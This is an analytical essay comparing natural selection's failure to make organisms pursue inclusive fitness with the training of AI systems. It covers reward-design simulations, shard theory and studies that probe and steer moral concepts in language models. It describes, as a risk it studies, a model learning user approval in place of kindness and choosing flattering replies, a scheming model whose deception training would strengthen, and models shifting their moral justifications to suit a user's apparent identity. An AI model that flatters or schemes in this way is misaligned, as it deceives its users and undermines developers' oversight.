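In the 1980s, researchers who applied evolutionary theory to human behaviour disagreed about what to measure. Some treated people as maximizers of inclusive fitness and checked whether their choices gave them more offspring under present conditions. The anthropologist Donald Symons thought this was the wrong test. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), he distinguished whether a trait helps its bearer reproduce now from what problem it evolved to solve. A hedgehog's habit of rolling into a ball is an adaptation against predators, even though it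 gets the hedgehog killed when the threat is a car.

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, the founders of evolutionary psychology, took the same view. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), they wrote, "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers," a sentence quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Adaptation Executors*. Selection can only favour mechanisms that worked well for an animal's ancestors. It cannot adjust one animal's behaviour to suit its situation, so the animal relies on those mechanisms wherever it happens to be. An essay on Read the Sequences, a website that collects Yudkowsky's early writing, applies this to the human taste for chocolate.

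Tooby and Cosmides also argued that a general-purpose mind with no built-in knowledge of food, mates or kin could not work. It would have too many possible plans to consider. With ten actions available at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 plans, and an animal that checked a million a second would need about three million years to check them all. It would also face the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts matter to a decision. A mind that knew only that it should maximize fitness would have to discover that a brother is a good person to share food with but a bad choice of mate.

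This is a good argument against a fitness-maximizer that inherits only the goal, but it is weaker against one that also inherits useful knowledge. Such an animal could rely on rules of thumb while still pursuing the goal, as chess players do.

### Yudkowsky's explanation

In his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagines people born with the goal of maximizing inclusive fitness and a library of facts about how to do it. They would stop eating sweets if sweets became harmful to reproduction, and they would have no interest in sex with contraception. Yudkowsky argues that an animal without hunger would still eat as long as it knew that starving animals don't reproduce, in reply to people who object that it would starve. He thinks it wouldn't need a separate drive for curiosity for the same reason, and he accepts that such a creature is possible in principle.

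Animals don't pursue inclusive fitness as a goal. A squirrel, for example, doesn't hoard nuts in order to pass on its genes. One explanation is the order in which brains evolved. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. Genes could build a brain that found fatty food rewarding, and the animal could learn where to get it.

When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding. This took much less change than rebuilding the brain around a new goal. Nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness until the twentieth century. A human engineer might have replaced all the old rewards with one goal and a list of facts, but selection can't redesign a whole system at once. Yudkowsky describes the result as "a thousand shards of desire". He speculates that selection might produce true fitness-maximizers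 given another billion years.

This explanation is plausible, but it is hard to test on a single species that learned to plan. It also treats our drives mainly as leftovers from a time when brains were simpler. If that is all they are, an animal that pursued fitness from the start should have done better than one with drives. Several formal models suggest the fitness-pursuing animal might have done worse.

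### Late and rare feedback

An animal that learns from experience needs results that arrive soon and often. Someone who eats three meals a day eats over a thousand a year, and usually learns within hours whether a meal was filling or made them ill. They may have a few grandchildren after several decades, and a grandchild's birth doesn't reveal which of those thousands of meals helped. Inclusive fitness is even harder to observe because it includes effects on relatives, some of which come after the animal's death.

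Suppose a mother wants to know which of two diets is better for her children, and 50% of children survive on one and 60% on the other. By the usual statistical standards, she would need nearly 400 children on each diet to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The economist Arthur Robson described this small-sample problem in 2001 and argued that rewards for intermediate goals, such as eating certain nutrients, reduce it.

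Reasoning could replace some of this experience, but it requires the right facts and a brain that uses a lot of energy. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a successful birth. Nobody is born knowing that figure or how it changes with age and health. Mutation and selection can adjust the strength of sexual desire far more easily than they can build in such knowledge.

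Some mistakes also kill without warning. In an example from Samuelson and Swinkels, crossing a snake-infested swamp is fatal one time in 1,000 and otherwise uneventful. Eating a poisonous mushroom is fatal two times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the eater ill. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe and crosses it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of dying. Someone who wrongly thinks the mushroom is safe will probably get sick once and stop, so their total risk of dying is about 0.2%. An inherited fear of snakes is therefore more useful than an inherited fear of mushrooms, even though eating one mushroom is more dangerous than crossing the swamp once.

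### Why an imperfect reasoner should enjoy eating

Samuelson and Swinkels built a model to explain why people care about anything besides descendants. An animal has to decide whether to eat some food that may be dangerous to get. If it eats, it will survive and reproduce with probability p, and if it goes without, the probability is q. The animal has only an estimate of each. Reproducing is worth 1 to it, and eating is worth y for its own sake. It eats if

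y + (its estimate of p) − (its estimate of q) > 0

An animal with y = 0 cares only about reproduction. Selection favours whichever value of y leads to the most reproduction.

They prove that the best y is zero only if the animal's two options are equally good on average whenever it thinks they are equally good. An animal that interprets its evidence perfectly meets this condition. When the condition fails, the best y corrects the animal's mistakes in these close decisions.

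In one example, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal perceives it exactly. q is always one third, but the animal's estimate of it is a random number between 0 and 1. When the two estimates are equal, p averages one half, so eating is better than going without by one sixth. An animal that cares only about reproduction turns down food too often, and the best correction is y = 1/3. The chances of reproducing are as follows.

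| Animal | Chance of reproducing |
|---|---|
| Cares only about reproduction | 50% |
| Also enjoys eating (y = 1/3) | 52.5% |
| Cares only about reproduction and knows both p and q | 55.6% |

The animal that enjoys eating does better than the equally ignorant one that doesn't. A better rule for interpreting evidence wouldn't generally remove this advantage. In the example, any single rule makes y = 0 the best choice for only one value of q, so an animal that faces many kinds of decision will usually benefit from drives. This depends on the animal using one rule for all its evidence. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that this assumption is unrealistic, but they think any brain's rules must be crude compared with the variety of situations it faces.

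In this model, the strength of a drive depends on the mistakes an animal would make without it, not on how important the activity is. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need a separate liking for courtship. The urge to blink is almost irresistible, perhaps because people rarely have good evidence that they should stop blinking.

Temptation may have a similar explanation. Our ancestors could probably judge the dangers of a hunting trip better than the chance of a famine next year. It would then have been useful for them to want food more when it was in front of them, so that they relied on their judgement about hunting but ate whatever was available. This could be why cashews on the table are harder to resist than cashews in the pantry.

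### Combining inherited and personal evidence

In a preliminary draft, *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) separate what selection has effectively recorded about the past from what an individual can observe. Suppose the ancestral record suggests eating 10 units of some food, a person's own observations suggest 14, and the two are equally reliable. The best choice is 12, but someone who cared only about offspring and had no access to the ancestral record would choose 14.

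Genes can correct this by making departures from 10 unpleasant. If x is the amount eaten and s is the amount the ancestral record suggests, the person should maximize

expected offspring − [λ/(1 − λ)] × (x − s)²

where λ is the ancestral record's share of the total reliability. Here λ is one half, so the second term has a weight of 1. If fitness falls with the square of the distance from the best amount, the person minimizes (x − 14)² + (x − 10)² and chooses 12. The drive supplies the ancestral information without the person having to know it.

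### A limited range of pleasure

A drive can also differ from what selection favours because an animal can't feel small differences. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a measuring instrument for comparing options. The 2005 draft of their paper assumes that happiness has a maximum and a minimum, and that an animal can't tell two options apart if the happiness it expects from them differs by less than some threshold. Without that threshold, the animal would choose the best option as long as more food always brought more happiness, however small the increase.

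Suppose that happiness runs from 0 to 1 and the smallest difference an animal can feel is 0.05. One tree yields 50 fruits on average and another yields 53, each with a standard deviation of 10. If happiness rises evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 100 fruits, the trees differ by only 0.03 in average happiness, and the animal can't choose between them. If happiness instead jumps from 0 to 1 at 51.5 fruits, the better tree offers about a 56% chance of happiness and the other about 44%, a difference of 0.12 that the animal can feel. Rayo and Becker prove that a single jump is the best design under their assumptions. The jump should be close to the average result of the best available choice.

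Suppose a good season raises the yields to 80 and 83. Both trees now almost always yield more than 51.5, so the animal is happy with either and again can't tell which is better. The jump therefore has to move as conditions change. In their simplest example, it moves to the animal's last yield, and in others it also depends on what its neighbours achieve. Selection for more fruit therefore produces an animal that wants to do better than before, or better than its neighbours. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, suggest that people's tendency to overestimate how much they will enjoy things may likewise solve an evolutionary design problem.

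### Searching for the best reward

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto simulated whole lifetimes of learning and searched for the reward function that made learners fittest. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, and the learner tries to collect as much reward as it can. The researchers scored fitness separately and compared reward functions by the average fitness of learners living in randomly chosen environments.

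*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes a simulation on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The locations changed between lifetimes but not during them. A learner gained a point of fitness for every time step in which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no points, but a thirsty learner could not eat, and thirst had a 10% chance of returning at each step. The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

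The simplest candidates matched the fitness score, with one number for being hungry and another for not being hungry. Many of the others did better. The best reward function was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Learners were hungry most of the time, so the difference between a reward of −0.05 when thirsty and −0.01 when not thirsty mattered most. It made thirst unpleasant even though thirst was not part of the fitness score. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-only one penalised thirst in this way. The penalty also had to be the right size, because learners too averse to thirst didn't eat often enough.

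In a second experiment, the food was in boxes and escaped unless the learner ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box while hungry less unpleasant than other hungry states, so learners played with the boxes before there was anything to eat. When food appeared, they were already opening boxes, while learners rewarded only for eating still had to discover that opening boxes led to food.

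In a later experiment by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors and could see a worm only on reaching it. After the bird ate one, the next appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird planned with a model of its world that it built from experience, but the model didn't keep track of which corridors the bird had just checked, and it kept predicting worms where the bird had found them before.

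The researchers combined a reward for eating with a reward for novelty, meaning any action the bird had not taken recently in the same situation.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best combination found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms got stuck and ate about one worm in its life, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. The best combination gave most of the weight to novelty and led to about 376 times as many worms eaten.

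The best reward function was certain to do at least as well as the fitness-only one, because the fitness-only one was among the candidates. The informative results are the size of the gap and which rewards won. The researchers also chose what the rewards could be built from, so the experiments don't show that mutation would produce a reward for novelty. And the bird was unusually handicapped because it couldn't remember which corridors it had checked. With that memory, a reward for worms alone might have worked well. Singh and colleagues say that a simple fitness-based reward would eventually be enough for a learner with a suitable algorithm, a stable environment and a long enough life.

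They found these rewards by trying large numbers of them. *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010) instead calculates how a small change in the reward function would affect fitness, then adjusts the rewards accordingly.

### When a proxy is the better solution

Selection favours animals that leave more descendants, whatever those animals want. Our lack of interest in fitness is therefore not necessarily a failure of selection, although the argument from evolution treats it as one. If an animal with limited knowledge leaves more descendants by pursuing food and sex than by pursuing fitness, selection will work against the goal of fitness whenever it appears. In the same way, a shop owner who wants profit might tell a new assistant to be polite and keep the shelves full, because an assistant who tried to maximize profit without understanding the business could easily earn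 the shop less.

Selection still failed to instill fitness as a goal that animals pursue in new conditions, but that may be weak evidence about whether short descriptions make goals easier to instill. Fitness may have a long description in terms of what most animals' brains can represent. The simulated learners didn't have this difficulty, because they could sense the event that counted as fitness, and the fitness-only reward was among the simplest available. The search still found better rewards. Even when a goal is simple and easy to install, an optimizing process may favour something else because the learner is not capable enough to pursue that goal well.

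The models explain less well why most animals lack a desire for fitness. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, the animals want to reproduce, and enjoying food only corrects their mistakes. Rayo and Robson's individuals also care about offspring, and the best rewards in Singh and colleagues' experiments still include eating. These results explain why selection would add proxies to a desire for fitness. To explain why most animals have only the proxies, we also need something like Yudkowsky's point that drives came first, or the fact that most animals can't represent fitness.

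### Proxies after a change in conditions

A proxy that works better in one environment can work much worse in another. Singh and colleagues didn't move their birds to a new environment, but the reward weights suggest how the birds would behave if worms always reappeared in the same corridor. The bird with the best rewards earns 0.989 × (1 − 1/20), or about 0.94, for an action it has not taken for 20 steps, but only 0.147 for eating a worm. It would probably keep wandering and eat only when it happened to pass the worm. The bird rewarded only for eating would keep returning to the place where it had found food, and the next worm would be there.

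Rayo and Robson's model can show how large a change has to be before a proxy becomes harmful. Suppose that inherited and personal evidence about how much to eat each have a standard deviation of 2 units, and that the errors are independent. Lost fitness is the average squared error, which is 4 for somebody who uses only personal evidence and 2 for somebody who weighs both equally. If the best amount shifts by d units and the inherited evidence stays the same, the second person's loss rises to

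2 + d²/4

A shift of 2 units raises the loss to 3, so the inherited drive still helps. A shift of 10 units raises the loss to 27, and the person would be much better off without the drive.

An animal that valued the drive only as a means to fitness would stop relying on it after such a shift. People do sometimes resist their drives. Samuelson and Swinkels think it is reasonable to resist the urge to gain 20 pounds before winter, since famine is now much less likely. But people who diet usually want to be healthy or attractive, not to have more grandchildren. People who use contraception know how it affects reproduction and use it for that reason. Rayo and Robson acknowledge that the drives they describe may not be best for fitness now that contraception exists.

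Samuelson and Swinkels's model implies that drives lose their value as an animal's understanding approaches perfection. Human understanding of reproduction has improved enormously in the past two centuries, but selection has had only about eight generations to weaken the drives. People therefore still have drives that evolved to make up for their ancestors' ignorance of what promotes fitness.

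## Separating a concept the learner has from one it must build

Hamilton defined inclusive fitness in 1964, long after human drives had evolved. Some critics of the argument from evolution think this is enough to explain why we don't pursue fitness, because selection couldn't make our ancestors want something they had no concept of.

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, made this case in a comment on So8res's essay. He and Alex Turner, the commenter TurnTrout, developed shard theory, which holds that most human values form during life as simple built-in rewards interact with experience. In Pope's account, genes set up how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but don't contain the resulting values. A person can value fitness only if they have a concept of it. None of our ancestors did, so selection couldn't favor a genetic variant that would make people value fitness once they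 understood it. It would have been a huge coincidence if the old rewards had led people to value fitness when biologists worked out the concept. Pope compares this to landing a plane at a particular airport when all you can do is shape its fuselage before takeoff, without knowing where the airport is.

Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, concludes that we can learn "roughly nothing" from evolution about how hard it is to align AI, partly because an AI will probably have a concept of human values during training. This conclusion is only as strong as the claim that selection failed to instill inclusive fitness as a goal because ancestral humans had no concept of it.

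### Why genes can't point to a learned concept

*Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) argues that genes can't directly attach a motive even to most of the concepts people do have. Turner imagines engineers who want an AI to value trees. Before training, they can't write a program that reports how many trees the AI believes there are, because nobody knows where in the network the concept of a tree will form or how it will be encoded. A genome has the same problem with the concept of death, because its contents are fixed before the brain has learned anything.

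Genes can use signals that always arrive in the same place. For example, a genome could connect the nerve cells of the retina to a circuit that releases reward at the sight of a cute face. But Turner doubts a genome could build a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about their family or believes that another person has higher status.

Turner argues that a genetically specified circuit can't reliably find a concept by its location, even if the concept forms in roughly the same place in most brains, because people blind from birth use their brain regions very differently. A circuit that detected the concept of a person by its usual location would miss it in them, and they would lack whatever concern for others the circuit normally produces. He put the chance that genes do detect such thoughts some other way at under 4%, raised it to about 8% after talking to another researcher, and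 later lowered it to 3%.

One commenter thinks that genes solve the problem with a crude cue that works at the right time. A newly hatched chick has a simple circuit that detects large moving things nearby. While the chick follows one, the learning parts of its brain build a detailed concept of that thing, which in nature is almost always a parent. The chick can also imprint on a human or a glider, as we would expect from a crude cue. The commenter explains sexual attraction and jealousy in a similar way.

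Another commenter points to systems that regulated hunger and fear long before the cortex evolved. The newer parts of the brain learn to predict signals from these systems, which links many learned concepts to them. Imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, for example, sets off the body's fear response. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that these systems give genes access to abstract concepts.

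These replies show that "inaccessible" is too strong a word for concepts that come with a detectable cue. They don't help much with fitness, which has no such cue.

*The heritability of human values* criticizes shard theory from the perspective of behaviour genetics, which studies how much genetic differences explain differences in behaviour. But genes can affect how well a brain region learns without specifying what it learns, so a trait can be heritable even if no gene encodes the concept involved. For example, mathematical ability is partly heritable, although our ancestors did no algebra.

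### Description length given what the learner represents

Pope's argument is about how much an optimizing process has to add to what a learner already has. Conditional description length, which Dingle and colleagues used to compare phenotypes, can measure this. For a goal g and a learner L,

K(g | L) = the length of the shortest program that specifies g when it can use everything L represents for free

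The learner's concepts serve as the reference language, and the invariance theorem allows a change of language to greatly alter the length of a short description.

Suppose a learner represents about a million concepts and we number them. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, 20 bits are enough to pick out any one. If the learner lacks a concept, we have to build it from simpler parts. With a stock of 1,000 parts, each choice takes about 10 bits, so a definition that uses 300 parts takes about 3,000 bits. Searching through definitions of that length would take vastly longer than searching through the million numbered concepts.

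If a modern biologist has a million concepts, and inclusive fitness is one of them, it takes about 20 bits to pick it out. Our ancestors lacked the concept but presumably had others, such as "child", "sibling", "half" and "more", from which it could be defined. A definition that used 30 of these concepts, at 20 bits each, would be 600 bits long. A gull would have to build the definition from much more basic concepts.

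A goal's total description is at most as long as the description of the learner's concepts plus K(g | L) and a small constant. When the learner gets its concepts from experience, the optimizing process has to supply only K(g | L), so a complicated goal can be easy to specify to a learner that already understands it. In a comment on So8res's essay, Turner similarly says that the complexity of values is probably relative to the learner. He adds that since humans ended up with human values, at least one kind of learner can form them easily. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any learner ends up with the values its own learning produces. The evidence would be stronger if a very different learner acquired the same values from the same experience.

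Turner's claim about genes also limits the 20-bit figure, because a 20-bit number works only if it picks out the same concept in every brain. If "grandchild" is concept 400,213 in one person and concept 77,950 in another, a genome that stores 400,213 will motivate the second person to pursue something else. The genome would have to store a procedure for finding the concept in any brain, which could take far more than 20 bits. An engineer who modifies a trained network doesn't have this problem, because the concept already has a location in that network.

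### The data must separate neighbouring concepts

Gradient descent doesn't look up a concept by its number either, so it has to get the 20 bits from the training data. Each example helps only if it rules out some of the alternatives. If every example ruled out half of the remaining concepts, 20 examples would be enough to find one concept among a million.

Some alternatives are much harder to rule out. Suppose that 999,000 of the concepts disagree with the intended one on half of all examples, while the other 1,000 are close neighbours that disagree on only one example in 1,000. After 20 random examples, we would expect about one of the unrelated concepts to remain, but about 980 of the neighbours. After 3,000 examples, we would still expect about 50 neighbours, and it would take about 7,000 to reduce that to one. If a neighbour never disagrees with the intended concept during training, no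 number of examples will rule it out.

The comments on *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used*, an essay on training language models with human ratings, give an example of such a neighbouring concept. Developers may want a model to be kind, but "the user would rate this text as kind" fits nearly all the same conversations. The two differ when, for instance, someone asks for an opinion of a hopeless business plan and would prefer praise. One such conversation, correctly scored, is more informative than thousands in which kindness and approval coincide. If the raters themselves reward the flattering answer, the data will favour the wrong concept.

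A learner that understands more may be easier to teach a goal in one respect and harder in another. If it has twice as many concepts, specifying one takes only one more bit, but the data may have to rule out many more similar concepts. Learners also favour some concepts over others before they see any examples, which can make the intended goal easier or harder to teach.

The essay proposes a way to make training more likely to favor the intended concept. Its author thinks light training strengthens whatever process inside the model produced the rewarded text. Developers would therefore first prompt the model to write as a very kind person, so that its understanding of kindness produces the answers they reward. This wouldn't work on a clever model that gave kind answers as a means to some other end, because training would strengthen the scheming, so the author wants developers to start while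 the model is too weak to scheme.

Pope also thinks the amount of relevant data matters a lot. Yudkowsky had said that getting an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell, without destroying the world, would be harder than aligning it with our basic notions of morality. Pope answers that there are roughly no examples of people duplicating strawberries and many of people acting on human values. If he is right, a goal that takes one sentence to state can be harder to instill than a far more complex one, provided that the training data contains many examples of the complex one.

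### Why people don't simply want many grandchildren

The strongest objection to the missing-concept explanation is that our ancestors had a concept very close to fitness. They could count their grandchildren and compare the number with other people's. A commenter on the RLHF essay argues that this count would have been a far better proxy for fitness than the motives we have.

By the figures above, "many grandchildren" would have taken 20 bits for someone who already had the concept, or perhaps 60 for someone who had to combine "many", "child" and "child" again. Yet the wish for grandchildren didn't become our dominant motive. The commenter feels better imagining a couple of grandchildren than none, but worse imagining 100, and says the desire to read books affects an ordinary day far more.

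The concept of a grandchild is a better test than the concept of fitness, because people came to understand fitness so recently that selection has hardly had time to act on how we feel about it. People have had the concept of a grandchild for many thousands of generations, and selection continued throughout. If having a concept were enough for selection to attach a strong motive to it, we should have a strong motive to have grandchildren.

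In reply, the essay lists the conditions selection would have needed to make people pursue fitness. People would sometimes have to want fitness, plan for it, and carry out plans that worked, and genes would have to be able to strengthen the whole tendency. Without the concept of fitness, people couldn't even begin to plan for it. They could have planned for grandchildren, but they may have planned badly, or genes may have had no way to strengthen the wish. The essay concedes that this argument makes the theory consistent with the evidence but doesn't make it better than its rivals.

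Bad planning is plausibly part of the answer. It is hard to work out that a friendship made today will lead to more grandchildren in 40 years, and easier to just like one's friends. The commenter guesses that an ancestor with only a grandchild counter would probably have left more descendants, but Singh and colleagues' simulated bird did poorly when it was rewarded only for eating, which makes that guess doubtful.

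Pope also appeals to late feedback, which explains why people don't learn from experience to want grandchildren, but not why selection didn't build in that desire. The delay doesn't prevent selection, since variants that lead to more grandchildren spread however long it takes. Late feedback answers the objection only if Turner is also right that genes can't attach a motive to the concept directly and so must work through rewards during life.

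Status is a difficult case for that claim. Turner lists noticing that someone has higher status as a thought genes can't detect, and status is about as abstract as a count of grandchildren, yet many people care about it intensely. This is probably because status comes with constant cues, such as attention, deference and tone of voice, which genes could make rewarding. Grandchildren also come with cues, including a baby's face and years of familiarity, and grandparents usually love them. But the number of grandchildren has no cue of its own, which would explain why people love the grandchildren they have without wanting 100 of them. Nobody has tested this explanation.

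James Payor, another commenter on So8res's essay, challenges Pope's premise. He thinks our ancestors had some sense of how numerous their descendants were and how powerful their family was, and he says he values some of these things himself. Pope replies that these concepts are related to fitness but not identical to it, and that the difference determines whether people will do things like donate as much sperm as they can. He adds that it is no coincidence that people care more about the concepts their ancestors had than about fitness itself.

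Payor's observation fits Pope's general theory well, since people's motives attached to concepts they had, but it counts against the claim that no concept close to fitness was available to selection. The concern for lineage could also come partly from culture, particularly in families with land or titles to pass on. Even if it is innate, it is one of many motives, and the others usually outweigh it.

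The missing concept therefore explains why we don't want fitness exactly, but it doesn't explain well why we don't want something much closer to it. The wish for grandchildren has a short description given the concepts people already have, yet selection didn't make that wish dominant. A short description might help more when the optimizing process can reach the concept directly.

### Moral concepts in language models

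Pope assumes that AI systems will represent human values during training. Researchers can test this by examining a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. A common method is the linear probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept from a weighted sum of these numbers. The weights define a direction, and the activations for texts that involve the concept should lie further along it.

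Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes on three models that had learned to predict text but had not been trained as assistants. Each probe was trained to detect one of six themes from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of moral judgment: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. For each theme, the study used 40 pairs of similar sentences, one moral and one neutral, and held back eight for testing.

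Comparing the directions shows whether a model separates the themes. Two directions have a cosine of 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The average cosine between the moral directions was about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The model therefore seems to distinguish the themes while also representing something they share. This pattern appeared early in training.

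Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on 300 dilemmas in which two of the themes conflict. In one, a nurse breaks protocol to ease a dying patient's pain. The probes distinguished dilemmas from neutral sentences with an average accuracy of 94.2%. Each dilemma's direction overlapped with those of its two themes 2.7 times as much as with those of a mismatched pair, but most of the direction was specific to the conflict.

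The models are small, with up to about seven billion parameters, and so is the sample. In the smaller models, a probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training sentences, so it can almost always separate those sentences perfectly, whatever they mean, and only its accuracy on new sentences is informative. Another language model wrote the sentences, and a probe might detect a habit in that model's writing about morality. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared direction could also reflect emotional content in general.

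Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 larger models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. To find a direction for each moral theme, they took a model's average activations on short scenarios about that theme and subtracted its average activations on the other scenarios. In a toy model with two activations, if scenarios about care average (3, 1) and the others average (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0), so the care direction lies along the first activation. They then checked the directions against Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral theme, and report that the models distinguish the themes in a way that matches human judgments.

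They also tested whether the directions affect the models' behavior by steering, which means adding some amount of a direction to the activations while the model runs. In the toy model, an activation of (2, 4) might become (4, 4). Steering shifted the models' moral judgments in predictable ways. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

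Yu and colleagues produced similar shifts with sparse features, which come from a second network that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of more specific patterns. These features allow a rough estimate of a moral concept's conditional description length. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, picking one takes 15 bits and picking ten takes about 128. Specifying a direction from scratch in a model with 4,096 activations per layer would take over 16,000 bits, even at 4 bits per number. The short description depends on the model having learned useful features, and the researchers still needed labelled scenarios to find the right ones.

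Models also represent some facts about minds. In 2024, Wentao Zhu and colleagues could tell from a model's activations whether a character in a story held a true belief, and changing those activations altered the model's answers about the character. None of these studies shows that a model represents exactly what its developers want it to pursue. Detecting that a sentence is about harm is much easier than knowing what a kind person would do in every situation.

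### Knowing a concept and being moved by it

A model that represents kindness also represents cruelty, since predicting human writing requires both. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions in models' activations for several character traits, including sycophancy and "evil". Steering along them made the models flatter users or suggest unethical acts. If a malicious goal takes as few bits to specify as a kind one, the model's knowledge can't determine which it will pursue.

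A model may also state a principle without following it. Yu and colleagues cite research in which models' judgments of concrete cases didn't match the abstract principles they endorsed, and other work in which models changed their moral justifications to suit the user's apparent identity. The RLHF essay raises the concern that the notion of kindness a model describes in conversation may differ from the one it uses to write a kind character. Training could strengthen the notion the model uses in writing while developers test only the one it describes.

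Steering shows that some moral concepts can affect a model's behaviour, which is more than showing that the model represents them. But the researchers chose which direction to steer in and how strongly. Ordinary training has to find and strengthen the right concept using only scores, and only experiments on trained models can show which goals result.

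## Comparing natural selection with AI training, cause by cause

The last premise of the argument from evolution is that the causes that kept natural selection from instilling inclusive fitness as a goal also operate in AI training. Some of the proposed causes apply to AI training much better than others.

| Proposed cause | Does AI training share it? |
|---|---|
| Selection shapes a genome, which builds a brain that does its own learning | Mostly no, though learning within a task partly restores the two levels |
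| Selection adds little information per generation | Partly, because a large update can contain little information about the goal |
| Nobody chose the conditions or the criterion | No |
| Our ancestors had no concept of fitness | Often no, because language models learn many moral concepts from text |
| Drives evolved before planning | No, language models roughly reverse the order |
| Animals were too limited to pursue fitness well | Yes for weak models, less so for capable ones |
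| Genes in one body had conflicting interests | No close equivalent |
| Several goals fitted the past equally well | Yes |
| The first adequate solution stayed in place | Yes |
| Conditions changed afterwards | Yes, though developers can retrain |

Developers first train language models to predict text, which gives the models many concepts, and only later train them to behave in particular ways. In Yudkowsky's account of human evolution, the drives came first and the concepts much later.

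The comparison holds better for the learner's limits. Like Singh and colleagues' simulated bird, a model that plans badly may do better by following a proxy, such as a rule of thumb, than by trying to work out what its developers want. It may keep following the rule even after it could do better without it.

### Two levels of learning

Natural selection changes genomes, whereas gradient descent directly changes the parameters that produce a model's behaviour. Pope (2023) relies heavily on this difference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Soares uses "sharp left turn" to mean that an AI's abilities grow suddenly and its alignment doesn't keep up, as he thinks happened with humans.

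Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, which he considers a low estimate. That comes to about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation. Selection then changes the mix of genomes slightly. In most species, death erases everything the brains learned, but human culture preserves some of it. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. He thinks this explains why human abilities grew so suddenly. He also thinks AI training has no comparable amount of wasted learning that could be put to use.

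Pope also thinks the two levels explain why people don't pursue fitness. A person born today starts with roughly the same learning machinery and built-in rewards as a forager, but learns from different experiences. Pope therefore treats foragers and modern people as two separate training runs, rather than as one system trained among foragers and then moved to a city. On this view, we should expect them to behave differently, and contraception isn't an example of a trained system misgeneralizing in new conditions.

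This description fits people better than it fits mayflies, which inherit their attraction to polarized light and follow it onto the asphalt. The description may also be less reassuring than Pope suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replies in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) that if different training data produce different values, developers should worry, because they keep training new systems on new data with new methods.

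According to a summary of *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Yudkowsky expects alignment to be harder with gradient descent than with natural selection because gradient descent is blunter. Pope answers that selection is the blunter process, because it could shape the brain only through the genome, while engineers train the whole system directly.

James Payor, who also disputed Pope's claim about missing concepts, replies that gradient descent is just as blind to what is inside a model. This is only partly true. Gradient descent calculates how every internal parameter affects the error, which selection can't do for the connections in a brain. But the calculation doesn't check whether those parameters amount to the goal the developers had in mind.

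A model with two parameters can show the difference. Suppose it scores possible replies to a user and gives the one with the highest score. The score is

w₁k + w₂a

where k is 1 if the reply is kind and 0 if it isn't, and a is 1 if the user would approve of it and 0 if not. The developers want the score to equal k. In the training data, users approve of every kind reply and of no unkind one, so k and a are always equal.

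If both parameters, w₁ and w₂, start at 0, a kind reply gets a score of 0 when it should get 1. The slope of the squared error is −2 for each parameter. With a step size of 0.1, both rise to 0.2, then to 0.32, and eventually to 0.5. If w₁ starts at 0 and w₂ at 0.6, they end at 0.2 and 0.8. Both models are perfect on the training data. But if the second model has to choose between a kind reply that the user won't like and an unkind one that flatters them, it chooses the flattering reply, because it scores the first at 0.2 and the second at 0.8.

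Gradient descent adjusted every parameter directly to reduce the error, but the starting values still determined which goal the model learned. Adding an example in which a kind reply is unwelcome would fix this, because the error would then be zero only at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Direct access to the parameters therefore helps very little until the data distinguish the two goals, but a great deal once they do.

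### Learning within a task

Some writers think that current AI systems have two levels of learning. Language models can learn in context, picking up a new task or fact from their input text without any change to their parameters. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* likens gradient descent to human evolution and in-context learning to human learning. Charlie Steiner, commenting on *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, suggests that evolution may become the better analogy if future systems do a lot of meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

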